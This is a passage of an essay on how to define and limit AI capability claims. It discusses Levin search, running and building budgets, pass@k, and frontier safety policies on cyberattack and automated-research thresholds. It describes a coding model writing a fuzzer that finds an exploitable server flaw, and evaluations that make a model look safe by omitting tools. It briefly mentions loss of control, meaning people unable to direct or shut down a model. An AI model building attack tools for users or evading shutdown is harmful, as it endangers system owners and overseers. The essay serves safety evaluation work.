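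But the general claim is much less useful than it sounds, because the prompt that fixes a failure may contain the solution, as when a user pastes in a chess engine for the model to copy. Any failure of a universal model can be blamed on the prompt, so blaming the prompt can't explain why one model fails where another succeeds.

The claim also leaves out learning. A proof of universality shows that some setting of a network's numbers, or some prompt, would produce the right behaviour, but training may never find it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the theoretical literature covers what transformers can express, not what they can learn. Kraus and colleagues studied whether transformers can learn, from short examples, to carry out longer computations of the same kind. They found that, under standard assumptions and with a fixed vocabulary, this will probably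 work only for problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements probably isn't in that class. If the vocabulary grows with the problem and the intermediate steps have a suitable format, transformers can in theory learn to simulate any Turing machine.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Lewandowski and colleagues. Their model gets the same prompt plus two symbols at every step, so a longer computation only adds more steps of the same kind. In ordinary use, a model has to work from its own output, which keeps getting longer.

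Reliability is a further problem. Qiao and colleagues tested language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. The models either answered in one go or worked as part of an agent that did one operation at a time and stored the result. With GLM-4.5-Air, using the agent raised accuracy from 73% to 83% overall, and by 35 percentage points on the longest expressions. Although the theorem shows that a perfect agent of this general design exists, this agent still got 216 expressions wrong. In 66 cases the model made an arithmetic mistake, in 60 it chose the wrong operation to do next, and in the other 90 it ran out of space or broke the required format.

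Simulating a computer with a language model would also be slow. A laptop can do a billion simple operations in about a second. A language model that simulated each one with a single call, at ten calls per second, would take more than three years. In practice it would take far longer, because the universal machine needs many steps to imitate one operation of a modern processor.

Programmability is the more promising idea, because it comes in degrees. Even among the random networks, which all ended up universal, some needed many more rounds of training than others before a codebook worked. This difference is measurable, but it is lost when every network is simply labeled "universal". For a coding model, one could ask how much of the program the user has to provide. A user who asks Flash for a program that plays 2048 well provides almost none of it, while a user who pastes in the finished program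 provides all of it.

### Running a program and writing one

The table below shows the two ideas side by side. "Constructive capability" has its everyday sense there, in which the system itself has to do most of the building.

| | Universality | Constructive capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Runs a program | Produces a program |
| Who writes the program | Someone else | The system |
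| What would demonstrate it | Correct execution of a finite set of rules | A working artefact |
| Does a new laptop have it? | Yes, apart from its limited memory | No |
| Does a random network with a codebook have it? | Yes | No |

Universality and the unbounded constructive definition are alike in one important respect. Both establish that a suitable prompt exists, but neither limits its length, the number of attempts or the time. Used as a standard of capability, either one gives the same list of tasks to every system that meets it.

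The parallel fails because Turing completeness concerns whether a system can run a program, regardless of who wrote it. A system can be good at running programs and useless at writing them, like the laptop. It can also write good programs without being able to run them. When Flash wrote its programs for the *AutoHarness* experiment, an ordinary computer ran them, so the result would hold even if Flash could not simulate a single step of a Turing machine. A model with a small context window and no external memory is not universal, but it might still write excellent short programs.

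However, a universal machine can run any program, including one that writes programs. In principle, someone could load the code and weights of a strong coding model into the string that a random network reads. The random network would then write software as well as the coding model does, but extremely slowly. The unbounded constructive definition allows any help, so it counts the random network as able to write software, even though the coding model supplied all the skill. Without a rule about outside help, the definition can't distinguish writing software from running a program that writes it.

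People on both sides of an argument about safety can misuse universality. A Turing-complete model can run an attack program that someone else has written, but this doesn't show that it can write one. A critic therefore can't use Turing completeness to refute every claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the claim may be about what the model can write. A developer also can't argue that a model needs no safety case because laptops are Turing complete and are sold without one, since a model might write the attack program for its user and a laptop doesn't.

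### Do universal minds differ only in speed and memory?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that human brains are Turing complete, so their hardware limits them only in speed and memory (Dwarkesh Podcast, *David Deutsch*). People can extend both with technology. He concludes that humans could, in principle, understand any idea that an AI could. He guesses that people could transfer a human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons.

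Deutsch's claim is about hardware, so it doesn't follow that capability is only a matter of speed and memory, or that listing what different systems can do is a waste of time. He attributes many other differences to software, which for him includes knowledge and skills. An adult who can't speak Mandarin has a brain that could run the necessary program but hasn't acquired it. The ape in his example also needs a program, and has to get it from a human. If someone asked whether an ape could safely fly a plane, we could reasonably answer based on the mind it has now.

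The hardware claim has also drawn objections. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubts that people can expand their brains' speed and memory easily or without limit. A commenter on the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that only a machine with infinite memory is universal, which no human or AI has. On this view, any real mind can only hold theories up to a certain size, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. The commenter adds that people can't wipe their brains and load new programs, so some built-in constraints may be permanent.

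Deutsch accepts part of this. He says that people could not solve many instances of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. His view may still be right about what minds could eventually understand with enough added hardware. But a capability claim is about a particular system over a particular period. If one model could design a working cyberattack on a power station in an afternoon and another would need a thousand years, the models may differ only in speed, but that difference is what matters to the people running the station.

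## Decide whether to exclude, separate or limit what the model builds

Making the constructive definition non-trivial requires changing the clause about what a model "could produce". The four obvious options are to delete the clause, assess each artefact as a separate system, measure building as its own capability, or keep the clause and limit it. Developers use versions of all four, sometimes in the same document.

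To compare these options, suppose a company wants to release a coding model and claims that the model can't find exploitable flaws in a popular web server. When testers show the model the server's code and ask for flaws, it finds none. But given a day and a rented computer, the model writes a fuzzer, a program that feeds malformed input to other software until something breaks, and the fuzzer finds a flaw that would let an attacker in. Is the company's claim true?

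### Count only direct capability

If only direct capability counts, the claim is true, because the fuzzer found the flaw and the model didn't.

This definition is easy to apply because testers score what happened during the test, without speculating about what the model might have built. It avoids the collapse because it doesn't move from the programs that exist to the programs a model could write. For a model that can't write code, the definition leaves nothing out.

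For a coding model, excluding what the model builds leaves out the case that matters most to the people running the server. It also leaves out the artefacts that people often fear such models will produce. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the capability levels at which the company requires extra safeguards. Its highest cybersecurity level, Critical, includes a "tool-augmented model" that can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" in many well-defended systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is a program that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The model writes the exploit, but the exploit breaks into the system, so on a strict reading even this isn't a direct capability.

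A defender of the definition can rephrase the task from "break into the server" to "write a program that breaks into the server", since a model writes through its own outputs. This keeps the definition from becoming trivial again, as long as testers run the program that the model actually wrote. But the testers then implicitly limit building, because they have to decide how long the model may work, which tools and hints it gets, and how often it has to succeed.

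Direct tests can also raise false alarms. A chatbot that guesses six-letter passwords at one per second needs almost ten years to try all 309 million of them, so it is not a threat. If the test has no time limit, the chatbot still counts as capable of cracking any such password.

### Assess the artefact as a new system

Another option is to attribute the capability to the fuzzer, not the model, and to assess the fuzzer separately. For this to work, reviewers need to know what counts as part of a model.

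It isn't obvious which software counts as part of a language model. A model can't answer a question without software that splits text into tokens and picks the next token from the model's scores, and commercial products add content filters, hidden instructions and tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function that turns a list of tokens into scores, and treat the rest as background conditions. They regard this choice as "largely conventional", but offer a rule for making it, which they call the "fixed point" perspective. Under this rule, it makes sense to treat a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and as a condition of the test if evaluators vary it.

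The rule clearly places the fuzzers outside the model, because the model writes a somewhat different program each time and so no particular fuzzer is a fixed point. If the company saved one fuzzer and loaded it for every test and every customer, that fuzzer would become part of the system the claim is about, and the claim would be false.

Two laboratories can apply the same rule and disagree about what counts as part of the same model. A Python interpreter is part of the model for a laboratory that always tests with it attached, but not for one that tests both with and without it. This is tolerable as long as each laboratory says what it held fixed. If a laboratory reports only that "the model" can't do something, readers can't tell which system it tested.

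Harding and Sharadin also consider scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work, for example by chaining many calls to it. They think sufficiently complex scaffolding alters the architecture and creates "a new model". This attributes capabilities to the right system. If an expert builds an elaborate attack system around a weak model, the system may deserve a dangerous rating even though the weak model doesn't.

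OpenAI's framework takes a similar approach to the systems that OpenAI itself releases or runs. It requires a new assessment for any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even if the company uses it only internally. The same applies to big changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). It also applies to distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if they prove unexpectedly capable.

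OpenAI makes an exception for models derived from one that fell below High, its lower threshold. These ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That seems sensible for a compressed copy, which is rarely better than the original. It would be a poor rule for artefacts in general, because they can be much better than the models that build them, as Flash's program for 2048 was.

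The main weakness of separate assessment is that the company has to decide on a release before its customers have built anything, so it misses dangerous artefacts that don't exist yet. If a customer's copy of the model writes a fuzzer a month later, nobody will submit it for assessment, especially if the customer wants to break into servers. Strictly applied, separate assessment also sends harmless systems back for review, such as a familiar chatbot that has just gained access to a calendar. OpenAI avoids this by requiring that the change be "significant", which leaves room for argument about borderline cases.

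What people can do with a model also differs from what the model can do. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model can't create malware. They leave such claims to another paper, but a safety reviewer has to consider them, because an attack harms a server's owners whether it is attributed to the model, the fuzzer or the customer.

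### Treat building as a capability of its own

A developer can measure how good the model is at building in general instead of assessing every artefact. The clearest examples are the thresholds for automated AI research, which concern models that build better models.

OpenAI tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

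Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had one threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. The 2026 version replaces these with a single threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

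Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly growth factor. If growth in computing power multiplies the effective scale of AI by 3 in a normal year, and better algorithms multiply it by another 3, the combined factor is 9. Doubling the rate fits two years' progress into one, which raises the factor to 9 × 9 = 81.

The case for such a threshold is that one ability can lead to many others. Anthropic explains that automated AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". This is now a near-term concern. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also reported reaching its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

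However, a model can be dangerous long before it can replace a research department. The coding model in the example needs only to write one decent fuzzer. It would fall far below either company's threshold for automated research, so a reviewer who relied on that threshold would miss it. The reviewer could also flag a model that greatly speeds up AI research by improving training code but can't help attack a web server. Flagging that model may be right for other reasons, but it would be little help in judging the company's claim.

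These thresholds are also hard to measure. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) argues that the acceleration test for Critical comes too late. It estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the test is met (seven months at five times the normal speed equals 35 months of ordinary progress). It also says that OpenAI leaves "generational improvement" and "several months" undefined, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety documentation without any external evaluators. It proposes halting development once an independent body finds that models can complete, half the time, tasks that take people two months.

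The objection about timing seems right, since an acceleration is visible only after it has begun. OpenAI's other test for Critical, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier warning, but it is no easier to define. Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It clarified in July 2026 that the acceleration test isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. A model could therefore make research much faster than it would otherwise be without meeting that test.

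Setting a threshold for building doesn't by itself keep the definition from becoming trivial. Anthropic's limit of five times the cost helps, but it applies to doing the research, not to building the researcher, so on a perverse reading even a weak coder could meet the threshold.

### Keep construction and limit it

The remaining option is to leave construction in the definition and say how much of it counts:

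> A model M is capable of a task T, within stated limits, if and only if M reliably builds an artefact that reliably does T, and both building and running the artefact stay within those limits.

The limits cover the time, compute and data for building the artefact, the resources the artefact may use on each instance of the task, and the help that M may get from anyone or anything else. With suitable limits, the definition counts what the model can do by building a fuzzer. If the company's claim allows a day of work and a rented computer, the model is capable of finding a flaw, and the claim is false. If the claim allows only an hour, the model may well be incapable of finding one, but readers can see the one-hour limit.

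This visibility is the main advantage. Verdicts can differ between models under the same limits, or for one model under different limits, without anyone having to argue about what "capable" means.

The obvious objection is that the limits are arbitrary. A model that needs 25 hours is hardly safer than one that needs 24, and an attacker with a larger budget can ignore the tester's limits altogether. The definition therefore misses any artefact just outside the limits. It can also flag a harmless model that rebuilds a tool anyone can download for free. Comparing the result with what people could already do helps avoid these false alarms. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons counts only help beyond "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons suggests a similar comparison, with a world that has only the best AI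 models of 2023.

Fixed numbers also go out of date. Anthropic's original 2023 policy included specific figures, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out what a model can do). In October 2024 the company replaced them with a more general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that new research could make specific methods obsolete.

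That is a good reason not to put a permanent number in a company policy, but it doesn't justify leaving numbers out of individual claims. A policy can require testers to match a realistic attacker, and each claim can state the hours, money and tools the testers assumed that attacker would have.

### How current documents describe the limits

Developers' documents already contain many limits, though they mostly concern the people using the model and not what the model may spend on building. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The wording in the documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR differs in useful ways:

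- **Tools.** OpenAI tests with "the best presently-available scaffolds". In its 2025 policy, Anthropic considered what a realistic attacker could gain from "scaffolding, finetuning, and expert prompting". A sample policy by METR includes trying "multiple agent scaffolds" and reading transcripts to check for simple failures.
- **Changes to the model.** OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do "if the weights will be released". Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. It also told testers to assume that someone might steal the model.
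- **Resources.** Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons assumes a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Its 2025 policy assumed a "moderately resourced group" without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information.

One footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy comes close to a constructive clause. The company left a margin in case someone modified or stole a model and used it "to create a model that has reached a Capability Threshold". Anthropic was probably concerned mainly with further training of the same model, but the wording also covers a model that builds a different one. Anthropic added that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

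None of this wording limits how long the model itself may work on an artefact. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity limits outside help by ruling out human intervention, but sets no limit on time or cost. In practice, the tests impose such a limit. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since better scaffolding may later get more out of the same model. If a model fails to build something in a test, a reviewer can likewise allow that it might succeed with better scaffolding.

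Legal documents raise the same questions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that refers to the code and has a heading for "Adequate model evaluation resources", so it gives at least some attention to the testers' own budget. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary for the EU code and a Californian law. It repeats the "tool-augmented" wording for cyberattacks, but it puts self-improvement under loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down. Loss of control is a real concern, but someone who reads only this document could overlook the simpler danger of an obedient model that builds what a malicious user asks for.

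The wording of the *Preparedness Framework* may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on the way.

### When to insist on a limited constructive claim

The four approaches can work together because they are useful at different moments. A direct test takes little effort, and if the model passes it, the developer doesn't need to ask what else the model could build. The fixed point rule helps the developer say which system the claim is about. When a model reaches a threshold for automated research, the developer may need to review many specific claims again. Separate assessment suits artefacts the developer already has and wants to use or sell. Only a limited constructive claim covers artefacts that nobody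 has built yet.

OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra shows why the details matter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. That was enough to defeat any claim that Astra lacked them, even though OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had them. It reached that conclusion by 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

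A reviewer should ask which tools those are. If they are ordinary tools such as a code editor and a fuzzer, we learn a lot about Astra from the result. But if they include a program that finds and exploits the flaws by itself, a much weaker model could get the same result by starting that program. The choice of tools matters even more when the claim is that a model can't do something, because a developer can make the model look safe by leaving out a tool that any attacker would have.

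A reviewer should insist on a limited constructive claim when all of these conditions hold:

- The developer is using the claim to justify a release or a reduction in safeguards.
- The model can write programs or train other models, or users can easily give it the means to do so.
- A program could do the dangerous task, or a large part of it.
- Users could run the artefact where the developer can't see or stop it.

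If one of these conditions fails, a simpler claim may be enough. A model that only labels photographs doesn't need a constructive assessment, and neither does a coding model that has already failed its safety review on direct capability. The third condition can also hold for physical tasks. A program might do the design work for a virus, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers a model connected to "tools and equipment".

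The web server company meets all four conditions. Its reviewer should reject the claim as written and ask how long the testers let the model build, what they gave it, and what happened when they ran the programs it wrote.

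## Limit what the artefact may cost to run

The unbounded definition becomes trivial because of the word "could", so one possible repair is to remove it. A model is then capable of a task if it reliably writes, today, a program that does the task. This excludes the uniform sampler and programs that a model might produce only after centuries or with an expert's help.

The repair fails because one short program solves every problem whose solutions a computer can check. Almost any model that can code can write this program, so almost all of them would count as capable of solving all such problems. The program is usually far too slow to be useful, but the repaired definition doesn't limit how long a program may run.

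### Levin's universal search

Suppose there are two methods for solving a problem, and nobody knows which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes a simple solution, which is to run both at half speed and stop when one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone.

The mathematician Leonid Levin extended this idea from two methods to all possible programs. His two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) states without proof that every search problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, apart from a constant factor and a small added term. The method now called Levin search needs a checker, a program that tests whether a proposed solution is correct. For a Sudoku puzzle, the checker confirms that each row, column and box contains every digit once.

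Levin search works like this:

1. Write all programs as strings of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Set a total of t = 2 steps for the first round.
3. Take every program p whose length l(p) is at most log₂ t bits. Allow it t × 2^(−l(p)) steps to run and have its output checked.
4. If the checker accepts an output, stop.
5. Otherwise, double t and start the next round.

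A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time in each round, and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The code in step 1 ensures that these shares never add up to more than 1. Programs that run forever don't block the search, because it cuts them off at the end of their share. The checker rejects wrong answers.

The share 2^(−l(p)) is also the probability of getting p by tossing a coin for each bit. Levin search is therefore a systematic version of the uniform sampler, with a checker to recognise success.

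*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives the whole procedure in fewer than ten lines of pseudocode. Language models have been able to describe it for years. In the blog post *The Levin Translation* (2024), Lance Fortnow asked Claude to translate Levin's paper from Russian and then to supply the missing proofs. Claude correctly explained that the algorithm runs all programs in parallel and gives them more and more time. But in its expanded version of the paper, the formula for allocating time was inverted, so each program gets less time as the search goes on. A coding agent that could run its draft would have a good chance of catching that mistake.

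### What the search costs

If p solves the problem, and running p and checking its answer take s steps, Levin search needs at most about

2^(l(p)) × s

steps. This follows from the shares. Since p gets 2^(−l(p)) of all the steps, the search as a whole has to take 2^(l(p)) times as many steps as p needs. (Running the programs one after another instead of in parallel makes it a few times slower.) Nobody has to know p in advance, and the bound holds for whichever successful program makes it smallest.

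If running and checking a 30-bit program takes a million steps, the bound is 2³⁰ × 10⁶, or about 10¹⁵ steps. A machine that does 10¹⁸ steps per second would take about a millisecond to reach that bound, and each extra bit doubles the time.

| Length of the program | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|
| 30 bits | About a thousandth of a second |
| 60 bits | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 billion years |

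A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text. For the 1,000-token program, the factor is about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, the same as the number of attempts the uniform sampler needs to produce it.

A cleverer search may not avoid this. *The program is still there* (2026) considers searches for a program that generates a given sequence, where the only feedback on each candidate is how well it reproduces the sequence. Under certain conditions, the computation that any such search needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program. This applies to evolutionary methods as well as Levin search.

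Knowing something about the problem does help. Chedid recalls that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the field, proposed storing solutions to earlier problems so that new programs can refer to them. If a 60-bit routine has a 10-bit name, every program that uses it becomes 50 bits shorter, and the search factor is divided by 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up from training equals the information that the training data share with the solution. Each relevant bit can therefore halve the search time, and 20 bits can make the search about a million times faster. Without a time limit, however, a system with a checker doesn't need to learn anything. For example, it could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs. Achille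 and Soatto conclude that we should measure intelligent behaviour by the rate of success per unit of time or compute. The repaired definition sets no time limit, so a model gets no credit for anything it has learned beyond how to write the search.

### A faster search with an enormous constant

Perhaps the factor of 2^(l(p)) is just a weakness of Levin's method. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed it for problems with a formal specification, such as a slow program that is known to be correct. Three processes run at the same time:

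- One goes through all possible proofs, looking for a proof that some program p always gives the specified result and does so within some time bound. It gets 10% of the computing time.
- Another calculates these time bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest. It also gets 10%.
- The last gets 80% and runs the best program found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

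For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where t_p(x) is the proven time bound for p on input x, and d_p and c_p don't depend on the input. For large enough inputs, if the time bound is quick to calculate, the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct and fast. *The New AI* mentions a later version that reduces the factor of 5 to barely more than 1.

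c_p is at least of the order of 40 × 2^(L+1), where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, that is about 10³⁰³ steps. The machine in the table above would need about 10²⁸⁵ seconds before the factor of 5 began to matter.

Computer scientists often use notation that leaves out constants and describes only how running time grows with the size of the input. Hutter warns that this notation "can be severely misleading", since it treats 10⁴² as a constant like any other. It can mislead in capability claims too. If any algorithm for a problem is fast in this loose sense, so is Levin search, and a reviewer who asks only for "an efficient program" might have to accept it. The limit has to be a specific number of seconds or steps for inputs of a realistic size.

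Hutter also proved that some program is both nearly the fastest and nearly the shortest for its task, again ignoring constants and considering only programs with suitable proofs. Because such a program exists, and because Levin search itself fits on a page, limiting the artefact's length cannot replace limiting its running time.

### Tasks without a checker

Levin search needs a fast checker, and Hutter's algorithm needs a formal specification. Hutter says his result "does not help at all" for "poorly specified problems".

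Some dangerous tasks have a checker, such as a program that tests whether a guessed password matches a stolen record or whether an input crashes a web server. But no program can quickly check whether a message would persuade a particular voter, or whether an altered virus would spread among people. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin search to tasks that involve chance, where a single success may be luck, but the adapted search still requires a way to run trials. Achille and Soatto call their setting "admittedly narrow", because most real problems require learning from data as well as searching.

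So the argument doesn't show that every coder can write a program for every task. For tasks without a checker, requiring the model to actually write the program rules out much more. But an inability claim usually covers a whole field, such as cyberattacks, and some tasks in it will be checkable. Evaluators like tasks that a computer can score, so the tests are often easier to check than the real threat, and an artefact that can use the scoring program has a checker.

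### How a running budget separates models

The running budget is the time, compute and memory that the artefact may use on each instance of the task. With a running budget of one hour, a model that can only write Levin search gets credit for the few problems that the search solves within an hour.

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time and memory a program uses matter in theory as well as in practice. Computability theory studies whether any program can solve a problem, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes. The difference between 10 and 20 seconds is of little philosophical interest, but some differences are large enough to be differences in kind. One of Aaronson's examples is the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

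Aaronson also considers what it means to know a number. In 2011, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A simple program is guaranteed to find the first prime larger than that eventually, but few people would say that they know this prime. Aaronson suggests that we know a number if we have a provably efficient way to produce its digits. More generally, he treats knowing how to do something as having a method that gives answers "in a reasonable amount of time". A model that offers Levin search as its chess program doesn't know how to play chess in this sense, because its method would eventually work but not in a reasonable amount of time.

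The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that raising a time limit by enough lets programs solve problems that no program could solve within the old limit. For example, some problems can be solved within n³ steps for inputs of length n, but no program can solve them within n² steps.

The proof resembles the proof that no program can always predict whether other programs stop. Let D be a program that reads the text of any other program, runs that program on its own text for at most n² steps, where n is the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. A program that always finishes within n² steps can't do the same job as D, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text. D needs somewhat more than n² steps, but n³ is enough for long inputs. According to Aaronson, a similar argument works for memory.

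The theorem guarantees that a tighter limit on running time excludes some tasks, but it doesn't identify those tasks or show which models can write programs for the rest. If the definition still counts any program a model "could" write, all general coders remain equal, since each "could" write the fast program too. The definition therefore needs both a limit on running time and a requirement that the model actually writes the program.

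*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle. Each cell in a long row contains 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 if they are the same. The task is to predict what the first cell will contain after 2²⁰ steps, or about a million.

The obvious program simulates every step, which takes about 550 billion cell updates. A faster program can skip the simulation because the immediate neighbour's influence cancels out after two steps, when the first cell depends only on its own starting value and that of the cell two places to the right. The same cancellation happens at every power of two, so after 2²⁰ steps the answer is 1 if the first cell and the cell 2²⁰ places to the right started with different values, and 0 otherwise. Even a program that has to move along the row one cell at a time needs only about a million moves.

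Suppose one model writes the simulation and another finds the shortcut. Both programs are correct, so without a running budget, the models count as equally capable. At a billion operations per second, the simulation takes about nine minutes and the shortcut about a thousandth of a second. With a running budget of one second, only the second model is capable of the task.

Sunehag uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach at each level of work, and "grind" for success through sheer effort. One chess engine may beat another when both have little time to think, but lose to it when both have more. The ranking of two models can similarly depend on the running budget, so it's better to report results for several budgets than for a single one that may not be representative.

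### The giant lookup table

A time limit alone isn't enough, because a program can save time by storing the answers. Aaronson discusses an extreme case based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a machine and tries to tell which it is. He assumes that no such conversation needs more than 10²⁰ bits. A table could then list every possible start of a conversation with a suitable reply, and a program could take part just by looking up the conversation so far and sending the reply listed for it.

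The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite. Aaronson concludes that anyone who thinks computers can't pass the Turing test has to argue about the resources required, because in principle some program can pass it.

Table lookup is fast in the usual idealised model of a computer. A program that follows one branch for each bit of the question takes a number of steps proportional to the question's length, but the number of table entries doubles with each extra bit. A table with a yes-or-no answer to every 20-bit question takes up 131 kilobytes. A table for 100-bit questions would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte drives, though each lookup might take only a few hundred steps.

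In practice, a person or computer would struggle to use such a table quickly. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes this point about the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. If the rules are an exponentially large table, a person with ordinary mental powers can't use it fast enough to satisfy the questioner. But a reviewer shouldn't rely on a time limit to catch such a table, especially if the limit counts only abstract steps.

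The running budget should therefore also limit memory, including the data stored in the artefact before it starts. A memory limit alone isn't enough either, because a program with B bits of memory can go through up to 2^B different states before it has to stop or repeat one. Even with only 100 bits, it could run for longer than anyone could wait.

A table that fits within the limit is acceptable. Good chess engines use tables of solved endgames, which Sunehag gives as an example of stored work. Such a table takes a great deal of effort to make, though little to use. The work of making it counts towards the building budget, which needs its own limit. Otherwise, a model could meet any running budget by doing the search beforehand.

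### Choosing the numbers

A running budget should reflect how someone would use the artefact. A chess program has to move before its clock runs out, and an attack on a web server has to work before the owners repair the flaw. The reviewer might let the coding model's fuzzer run for a day on one rented computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and a terabyte of storage.

The exact figure matters little for excluding blind search. At a billion steps per second, a computer does about 9 × 10¹³ steps in a day. If running and checking a successful program takes a million steps, Levin search is guaranteed to find it in that time only if the program is no longer than about 26 bits, or three characters. A machine a billion times faster would raise this to 56 bits, or seven characters. The figure matters much more when comparing two decent fuzzers that take 20 and 30 hours to find a flaw, because a one-day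 limit would exclude only the slower one.

The budget also has to include the computation done by any tools the artefact uses. A three-line program that sends every position to a chess engine on another computer uses very little time and memory of its own, so it will seem remarkably efficient if the reviewer measures only those three lines. Aaronson makes a related point about the philosophical argument that a waterfall can be interpreted as computing anything, even chess moves. To get a chess move from a waterfall, someone would have to translate the position into a state of the water and translate the result back, and the translation would almost certainly do all the computation needed to find the move.

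Even a strict running budget doesn't exclude the program that prints "yes" and happens to be right.

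## Limit the attempts and require reliable success

The program that prints "yes" fits within any budget, but it would be right only by luck. The limited definition excludes such luck by requiring reliability, so it must specify how many times the model may try and how often it has to succeed.

### How pass@k works

Researchers who test language models on maths and programming often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, this is the formula already used for repeated attempts at writing a program:

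pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The pass@k metric is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. As k grows, this probability tends to 1 for every problem that the model has any chance of solving.

At a fixed k, the score is still informative. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compares a problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts with one that it solves in 0.01%. In 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% for the first problem and 2.5% for the second. In 100,000 attempts, the difference practically disappears because both chances exceed 99.99%.

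Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k by generating n answers, where n is at least k, and counting the number c that are correct:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 3, the fraction is 56/120, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

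### The dispute over the reasoning boundary

In 2025, the choice of k became central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves results on the first try. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained model can also solve problems that the base model (the same model before this training) could not.

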